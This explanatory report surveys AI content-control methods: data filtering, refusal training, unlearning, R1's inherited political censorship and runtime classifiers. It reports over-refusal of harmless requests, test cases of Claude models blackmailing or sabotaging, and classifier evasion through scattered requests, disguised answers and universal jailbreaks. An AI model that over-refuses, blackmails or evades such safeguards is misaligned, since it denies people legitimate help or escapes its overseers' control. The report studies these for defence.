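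This method tolerates bad labels. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also mainly changes those weights. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as it would have learned from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The method needs about 5% or 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. The largest model in these tests had only 254 million weights. Shilov and colleagues expect the method, like filtering, to be weak against knowledge supplied in the prompt.

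Anthropic and its partner AE Studio extended the idea to several subjects at once. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Since each module can be on or off, one training run yields 16 versions (2⁴). Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered version needs its own training run. In models of up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

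*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with training against the removed material. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Performance on biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, fell slightly more than under filtering alone.

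These experiments give very different answers to the question of how much retraining it takes to undo a filter:

| Experiment | Subject removed | Filtering alone | Unlearning | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | Biothreat proxy knowledge | Resisted about 300 million tokens | Not tested in this form | None |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million weights | Biology in Wikipedia | 85 to 92 million tokens | 13 million | 92 million (localization) |
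| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion weights | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens | 0.15 million, on top of filtering | 2.1 million (suppression) |

The figure of 0.1 million tokens is only about the length of one novel, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found the safeguard far more durable. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies measured recovery. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions. Glarou and Jaggi retrained their models on medical articles and measured how well the models then predicted other medical articles, so a model could recover partly by picking up the style. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biothreats, and the remaining text presumably still taught the models a good deal of it.

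The figures are therefore more useful for comparing methods within one experiment than for predicting how long a released model's protection would last. Glarou and Jaggi's twentyfold gain over filtering is large, but two million tokens is still a small amount of text for anyone with the weights. Their method's advantage grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model, so it may help more in the models people use.

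### What filters throw away

A filter can only remove text from a corpus, whereas governments can skew one by adding text, for instance through state media on the open web. The best-documented losses from filtering are in C4, a public corpus that Google researchers made from an April 2019 web crawl. One of its filters dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which was originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting rude queries.

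In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this filter and examined the pages it had removed. Only 31% of the excluded pages they sampled fell into groups with largely sexual content. Others were about science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed, including some that discussed same-sex marriage.

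The filter also removed some dialects of English far more often than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated that it dropped 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They inferred dialect with a statistical model built from tweets and census data, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too wide for that uncertainty to explain.

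The list was also more likely to remove long documents, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. Judging by the sizes Dodge and colleagues give for the corpus with and without the list, it removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. It would have removed a full history of My Lai that quoted one soldier's obscenity but kept a two-paragraph summary that left the quote out. Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using such lists. The keyword screen in *Deep Ignorance* is better because it uses technical terms and requires two of them, but it should have the same bias against long documents unless a classifier follows it.

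The bad-word list only partly explains why C4 contains so little African American English. The dialect made up 0.07% of its pages, and the removal rate implies that it would have made up only about 0.12% without the list. Filters not usually considered content control may also have removed some of it. Developers commonly use "quality" filters to select well-written text, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that those trained on sources such as Wikipedia tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, examined how another corpus's filters scored sentences containing such slang and how well a model trained on that corpus predicted them. The model's performance was related to the quality score but not to the toxicity score, so the quality filter may be the likelier cause of the gap.

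Later filters have not solved the problem. *What Are They Filtering Out* (2025) compared strategies for removing harmful text and found that all the rule-based and classifier-based ones removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

OpenAI found that filtering an image model's training data can amplify gender bias. When prompted with "a ceo", the model trained on filtered data produced almost all men, more so than the unfiltered model. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased as well.

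OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting each dog picture twice restores the balance. OpenAI could not do this by hand for every subject, so it trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one. A probability of 80% meant that similar images were four times as common in the unfiltered collection (0.8 / 0.2), so OpenAI gave that image a weight of 4. This brought the changes for "woman" and "man" to about 1% each.

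Reweighting restores proportions, but it can't recover content that appeared only in the removed images. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also loosened the filters. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

### Putting material back

OpenAI argued for strict filters on the grounds that a developer can add what is missing later. This is probably right for a handful of facts, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn a subject less well after pretraining than during it. The *Deep Ignorance* result also implies that the more retraining a filter withstands, the more retraining a developer may need to undo it. The developer has advantages over an attacker, though, such as the discarded documents and much more computing power.

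The surest way to restore material that was wrongly left out is to train the model again on a corrected corpus. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs took about five days on 128 specialised chips, and their contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000. The developer would then have to repeat any later training, including refusal training. Removable modules would avoid retraining only for subjects that had been separated in advance. A developer could put a virology module back, but would have no module for a history book that a keyword filter had dropped by accident. A search tool can supply the book more cheaply than retraining, provided that the assistant has one and its index includes the book.

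Somebody also has to notice when a filter removes the wrong material. Dodge and colleagues could examine the bad-word list's effects because they could rebuild the corpus without it. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, called the AI companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributed this to competition and worries over copyright. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mention such filtering give precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result, so a historian whose work was removed would have no list to check.

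## Training a model to refuse or forget

Refusal training and unlearning, unlike filtering the training data, can restrict an existing model. Both methods cost far less than training a new one, but the information often remains in the weights after the model stops giving it in answers.

### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is to train the model on example requests, each paired with a good reply written by people or another model. Some of the replies are refusals. Training raises the probability of every token in the replies, as pretraining did for ordinary text. The model learns a pattern from these examples and applies it to requests outside the set.

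Preference training adds comparisons, in which reviewers see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to score replies so that the difference between two scores predicts the reviewers' choice. In the usual formula, the probability that reviewers prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores, so if A scores two points higher, the probability is 88%. The main model then writes many replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

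Neither method requires anyone to write the rule down, so the model may learn a different rule from the one the developer intended. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models trained on identical examples can adopt different values, depending on which written description of their intended behaviour they trained on beforehand.

Developers therefore also train on written principles. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI adds the relevant content policy to a request and has a model reason about the policy before it answers. Another model discards the answers that break the policy. OpenAI then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the request, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Anthropic trains Claude using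 *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants, and admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

### From refusals to partial answers

OpenAI trained its o3 model either to answer a request or to refuse it. Yuan and colleagues gave the model two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance. It fully answered the one phrased in technical language and refused the blunter one. The refusal depended on the request's wording, although any harm would have come from the answer.

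For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI replaced this approach with what it calls safe completions. The training examples show three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without the operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one score from 0 to 1 measures how helpful a reply is and another measures how well it complies with the policy. The reward is the product of the two. Some invented scores for the fireworks request show the effect:

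| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every technical detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with a few risky details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal of the details, with advice on standards and licensed experts | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward, so training encourages the model to find something useful that it can say. OpenAI also changed the policy, under which the model previously had to refuse requests that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. The new policy forbids answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. If the user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even when the information is generally harmless.

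Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT conversations. The model trained on safe completions was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, though the helpfulness score counted only answers that had passed the safety check. OpenAI was testing its own method, and AI graders did much of the scoring. Still, this controlled comparison is better evidence than a comparison of two products. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

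The drawback is that readers may not notice that an answer is partial. If the assistant refuses, the student knows it is withholding something, but the student may not realise that a smooth summary of My Lai leaves out the killings of children. GPT-5's reply about the fireworks did list what it would not provide. The reward encourages this openness, because a clear and well-reasoned refusal counts as helpful, but does not guarantee it.

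### An unlearning method, step by step

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a common unlearning method adapted from preference training. It treats the unwanted text as the rejected reply in a comparison, without supplying a preferred reply.

1. The developer assembles a "forget set" of text to remove and a "retain set" of text whose contents the model should keep.
2. The software takes a passage from the forget set and calculates r, the probability that the current model gives the passage divided by the probability that the original model gave it. At the start, r is 1.
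3. It adjusts the weights to make the passage less likely, which is the reverse of ordinary training. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where β is a setting that the developer chooses.
4. It also trains on the retain set in the ordinary way, to limit the damage to everything else.
5. The developer repeats this until the model does badly enough on the forget set.

The formula in the third step reduces the strength as the passage becomes less likely. With β set to 1, the strength starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 by the time the passage is a ninth as likely as it was at the start. Gradient ascent, an older method, has no such reduction and can continue until the model writes nonsense.

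To test whether a model has forgotten something, researchers need to know exactly what it learned and from which text. The TOFU benchmark, described in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), makes this possible with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, 20 for each. Researchers first train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They check how much of each correct answer the model still reproduces, word for word and in order. They also ask about the other invented authors, real authors and the world, because a model that had forgotten everything would pass the first check. Another test, closer to a copyright dispute, requires the model to forget four of the seven Harry Potter books but keep what it learned from a fan encyclopedia about them.

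Unlearning can fail by leaving the targeted information in place or by damaging the model's output. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) gives examples of both from a small model that was supposed to forget two of the invented authors. After NPO, the model often repeated the original answers almost word for word. A rival method that trained it to give fixed refusals stopped the leaks, but the model sometimes produced repeated phrases or meaningless tokens. Some of the test questions are also rather easy to guess, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born (Kuwait City).

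### Why the knowledge often remains

Refusal training can change how a model responds without removing what it knows. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence saying that the user planned to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to internal signals for harm and refusal, which stopped the model from attending to the correct option. Weakening one refusal signal brought accuracy back to 93%. The researchers present this as preliminary work on one model, but it shows that the model still had knowledge it was failing to use. For an innocent user, this form of refusal is worse than a plain "no" because the model gives wrong answers.

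Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reports the figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026). Some of the 23 models scored close to 25% on a four-option test, the same as guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. For 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

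The methods hid the answers in different ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupts the internal signals, much like the circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues compared with data filtering. In models treated with NPO and three other methods, the answer seems to form about halfway through the calculation and disappear shortly before the output. The changes can be very small. In several models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons, the small units that make up much of the network, made some of the suppressed answers the model's top choice again.

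Somebody without access to the weights can also find hidden knowledge. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) used a second language model to write and refine questions for models that had supposedly forgotten TOFU authors under six unlearning methods. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) reports on a similar stress test and warns that a model can pass the standard tests without being resistant to recovery. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered facts in up to 84.3% of tests. That figure is not typical, but the worst case matters to anyone who relies on unlearning to protect private data.

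Retraining is a harder test. Xinzhiyuan recounts a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on other facts that they could not have inferred from the retraining. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so they must have been in the weights all along.

This is probably why data filtering withstood retraining so much better than the post-training safeguards did in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, but may only have to undo a learned behaviour in a model trained to refuse or forget. Many people already remove refusals from models. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that their refusals have been removed, and users have downloaded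 some of these millions of times.

Suppression may be good enough for a hosted model, but it is weak protection for an open-weight one.

### Refusals that travel with the weights

A downloaded model keeps its refusals until somebody removes them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Users soon noticed that it avoided certain political subjects even when they ran it on their own computers, where DeepSeek could not filter its answers.

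In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) measured R1's avoidance of political questions. They took 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, drew up 96 sensitive categories and gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. To exclude ordinary safety refusals, they dropped any question that one of three other models flagged as harmful. They then kept only the questions that R1 would not properly answer, which left 10,030 prompts. Because the prompts were selected this way, they can't show how often R1 avoids political questions in general. To test that, the researchers wrote 30 new questions for each category, and R1 avoided every question in 66 of the 96 categories.

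R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of its responses to the 10,030 prompts. In the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and recited a stock passage praising China or its government's position. A student who asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement would get a confident paragraph about national reunification.

The researchers put the same prompts to related models and to R1 in other languages:

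| Model | Share of the 10,030 prompts it avoided |
|---|---|
| R1 in Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1 in Korean | 81.3% |
| R1 in Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, the general model behind R1 | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version | 0% |

DeepSeek made the distilled models by training other companies' open models on about 800,000 samples from R1. Surprisingly, they learned R1's skill at mathematics but not its political restrictions, presumably because the samples contained very few political questions. The restrictions were in R1's weights, and a model that started from different weights would have had to learn them from examples.

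Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples, then trained a small model on the mixture. The model avoided 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. With ten examples that all used the same refusal sentence, it avoided 98.5%. The model also began to avoid other Chinese political subjects and sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. A developer could therefore add a political restriction with a few dozen training examples, and ordinary performance tests would not reveal it.

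Companies that build on another developer's model can inherit such a restriction without choosing it. Ito and Takaguchi (*Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, 2025) found 19 open models from six Japanese companies that were built on Chinese models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. They tested four of these, along with 17 Chinese and four Western models, on 300 political questions from a Chinese test set. The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of questions on average, the Japanese ones on 11.7% and the Western ones on 5.8%.

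Individual models varied widely around these averages. Two of the Japanese models never refused or hedged, while the other two did so on 11% and 35.7% of questions. All four had been trained further on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why this had removed the refusals and hedging from only two. One Chinese model also never refused or hedged, while one of Meta's Llama 2 models did so on 21.3% of questions. Many of the questions ask for help with propaganda or disinformation, which a model might refuse for reasons unrelated to China.

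The count probably also misses some political restriction, because Ito and Takaguchi searched the answers for set phrases such as "I cannot answer". When asked about Taiwan, one of the Japanese models said that the island is an inseparable part of China, which such a search would not catch. If the Japanese models inherited R1's tendency to give far more stock answers than refusals, 11.7% is too low. Some of these companies' models appear in projects supported by Japan's government as "domestic base models", and that label gives buyers little reason to check.

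Perplexity, an American search company, removed the restriction deliberately. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how Perplexity made its version of R1, called R1 1776. Human experts listed about 300 subjects censored in China. Perplexity collected 40,000 prompts on those subjects, prepared factual answers in R1's reasoning style, and trained R1 on them. On 1,000 test prompts, the share of censored answers fell from about 85% to zero. Scores on language and mathematics tests barely changed. The largest drop was on competition mathematics, from about 81% to 79.8%.

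Open weights let a deployer undo the developer's political choices with a modest dataset and some further training, but the new answers aren't necessarily right. Naseh and colleagues also got full answers out of the original R1 and used GPT-4.1 to compare them with R1 1776's. GPT-4.1 rated the original's answers more accurate 58% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. An AI judge can make mistakes, but the result suggests that a model can stop refusing a subject and still be unreliable on it.

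### Refusing harmless requests

Refusal training can also make a model decline requests that its developer never meant to restrict. XSTest, introduced by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2023, measures this with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. A typical prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Some models of the time refused such questions, much as a crude word filter would. The benchmark also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Graders classify each reply as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

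OR-Bench followed in 2024 and used language models to produce prompts on a larger scale. It has 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but are not, including about 1,000 that are especially hard. It also has 600 that are harmful. Models that rejected more of the harmful prompts generally rejected more of the harmless ones too.

Chinese regulators have turned a similar measure into a requirement. Ito and Takaguchi describe a 2024 standard for public AI services that sets two tests of at least 300 questions each. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one and no more than 5% in the other. A company that makes its model refuse everything political would fail the second test if enough of the questions in it were about politics. The standard leaves the company to decide how the model should handle questions that fall between the two sets.

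More recent models can do well on harmless questions about difficult subjects. In Perplexity's 2025 test of politically sensitive prompts, judges rated about 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers as censored, 1% of o3-mini's and none of GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-V3 scored 73%, far above the 13.4% that Naseh and colleagues measured on their own prompts. The two tests used different prompts and judges, and Perplexity also counted evasive answers, so an over-refusal rate means little without details of the test. A low score on one subject also doesn't guarantee a low score on another, so a model that discusses Tiananmen freely might still refuse to give a graphic account of My Lai.

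### Whether a model can apply a rule with judgement

The best argument for putting a restriction in the model is that the model's response can depend on context. A rule against helping with violence should not stop a student from learning how a massacre happened, and a model that has learned the reason for the rule could distinguish the two cases. OpenAI's safe completions offer some support, since GPT-5 learned to answer part of a request and withhold the rest. But the argument also depends on the model applying that reason in situations its developer did not foresee.

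In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this with a different kind of misbehaviour. They placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI working on its own could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

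The researchers then tried examples in which a user faces an ethical problem and Claude gives careful advice. These looked nothing like the test, but three million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone but behaved badly in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

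This suggests that a model can learn a principle more readily from reasons than from correct behaviour alone. It is only indirect evidence about content control, because blackmailing an engineer differs from deciding how much to tell a student. However, Lindsey (2026), writing for an Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

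A model can therefore do things that a list of forbidden words cannot, but a developer can't assume that it will do them on an untested subject, because refusals can be inconsistent. o3 treated two versions of one question differently because of their tone, and R1 avoided nearly all of Naseh and colleagues' prompts in Chinese but answered more than a third of them in Farsi. A person who understood the rule would have applied it the same way in both languages.

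## Classifiers that check requests and answers

Trained refusals are slow to change because the developer must retrain the model and then check that the new behavior holds in other wordings and languages. A runtime classifier, usually a smaller AI model, scores each request or answer for how likely it is to break a rule, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold. The developer can change the classifier's rules or threshold without retraining the main model.

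### What the classifier reads

An input classifier reads the request before the main model does. If it blocks the request, the main model doesn't have to generate an answer, but the classifier has to predict from the request alone whether the answer would be harmful. An output classifier reads the answer itself, which is better evidence, but the answer can be ambiguous without the request. For example, "Use about twice as much" could be advice about flour or about explosives. An exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together.

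Many assistants display an answer word by word as the model writes it. An output check must then either hold the answer back until it is complete or work on unfinished text. If it works on unfinished text, a student might read three paragraphs about My Lai before the check stops the answer.

### Severity levels in a general-purpose filter

Microsoft runs a filter alongside the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, which Primo Research Assistant uses. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* lists four categories: violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. The filter rates a text in each category as safe, low, medium or high. By default, it blocks requests and answers rated medium or high. Optional classifiers give a yes or no on other matters, such as whether an answer copies existing text.

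When the filter blocks a request, Microsoft returns an error code to the application, with a message that the prompt triggered its content management policy. The application's developer chooses what the user then sees. Any customer can adjust the thresholds, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filter partly or fully off.

Each threshold applies to a whole category of content. If a customer raises the violence threshold to allow graphic history, which library users may well search for, the filter also allows other text that it rates as equally violent. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that the default settings sometimes block legitimate inputs, especially ones containing personal information, and recommended a custom filter.

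### A narrow filter trained on written rules

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers for a much narrower purpose, which is to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the training:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
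2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of every kind on the list.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known attempts at circumvention.
4. The developers add harmless requests from other sources, to reduce false alarms.
5. They train one model to classify requests and another to classify answers.
6. They choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks while keeping false alarms on test conversations below fixed limits.

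The list of permitted content matters as much as the forbidden one, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may classify all chemistry as forbidden. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a set threshold.

Anthropic then offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, meaning a single method of getting past its safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions. None of the methods in their 113 reports got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One method seemed to succeed because a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

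The prototype would have been useless as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The better-known figures come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%, so the broader rule blocked considerably more harmless requests.

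The 0.38-point rise is also uncertain. It amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that it was not statistically significant. The same page reports a week-long public test on chemical weapons, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours. The system held for five days, then four people got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout and gave participants instant grades on their attempts, which a real attacker would not have.

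### A cheap first screen

Checking every exchange with a capable classifier takes a lot of compute, and most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by checking in two stages. A screen that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The screen can raise many false alarms, because each one only triggers a second check that the user never notices.

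The final system screens traffic with a linear probe. Claude computes thousands of internal signals for each token as it writes, and the probe multiplies each signal by a fixed number and adds up the results. This takes almost no extra computing because the signals already exist. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

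The system then combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. Each score z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose a student's question about the history of nerve gas gets a score of 2 from the probe, or 88%. If the classifier gives −3, or about 5%, the combined score is −0.25, or 44%. If the threshold were 50%, a figure invented for this example, the student would get an answer. Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

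The stronger classifier reads whole exchanges. The researchers had found that attackers could get past the older pair of classifiers by scattering a request through harmless text or by disguising the answer, and both tricks are easier to spot with the question and answer side by side. They compared four systems:

| System | Extra computing (older system = 100) | Serious flaws found | Production traffic refused |
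|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Here, a serious flaw means an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. If that classifier increased the compute needed to run the model by roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system increases it by less than 1%.

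Its refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the older design when Cunningham and colleagues measured it themselves. Their headline comparison uses the 0.38% from the earlier paper, which makes the drop look larger. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is good but limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious flaw, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate of flaws, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The exchange classifier's rate would have produced about two, so the test cannot show that the final system is more robust than the exchange classifier. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable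 effort.

### When harmful requests are rare

Most of a classifier's refusals may be mistakes even if it wrongly blocks only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. If a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones, it will correctly block 95 exchanges and wrongly block about 5,000. The table repeats the calculation with a rate of 0.38%.

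| | 0.05% of harmless exchanges blocked | 0.38% of harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Harmless share of everything blocked | 98.1% | 99.8% |

The system blocks about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one at the lower false-alarm rate, and 400 at the higher rate. Catching more harmful exchanges would hardly change these ratios, since the system misses only five. For half of the blocked exchanges to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

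Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what the classifier prevents. Blocking 53 harmless questions to stop one serious attempt to make a chemical weapon seems worthwhile to most people, but the same ratio would be hard to defend for rude jokes. A narrow classifier for catastrophic harms is therefore easier to justify than a general one with the same accuracy.

The mistakes also fall unevenly. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. If the mistakes were spread at random, someone who made 20 requests a day would meet one about every 100 days. If all 5,000 instead fell on the 1% of traffic that concerned chemistry and biology, the service would wrongly block one in 20 of those exchanges. A chemistry teacher could then reasonably find the system unusable, even though other users would hardly notice the mistakes.

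### Changing the rule after release

An operator can change a threshold in minutes, because it is a number in a program the operator runs, and every user gets the new setting at once. A new rule takes longer if the classifier has to learn it, but the developer still trains only the small model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, is an example of both the speed and the drawbacks of such changes.

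Anthropic released the same model to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5, which came with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Within days of the launch, Anthropic revised the system card, its report on the model's tests and safeguards, to record a change to one of Fable 5's other safeguards.

Then Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the models, trained an improved classifier and restored access on July 1. The new classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

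Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only this probably harmless material. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as this kind of minor breach, and reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The margin makes sense as engineering, but it means that a refusal is poor evidence that the request was dangerous.

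At launch, Fable 5's margin for biology was so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, then retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In tests, biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. Ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results should now usually get through, but the classifier still blocks professional work in virology and drug development.

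After a block on Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable Claude model, so a student with a biology question still gets an answer. This makes each false alarm less harmful, though the user loses the abilities they chose the stronger model for. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's own results for the next version, Fable 5.1. Its cybersecurity safeguards lowered its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, by 5.1 points, although the affected tasks had no cybersecurity content. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests also ran on the fallback model.

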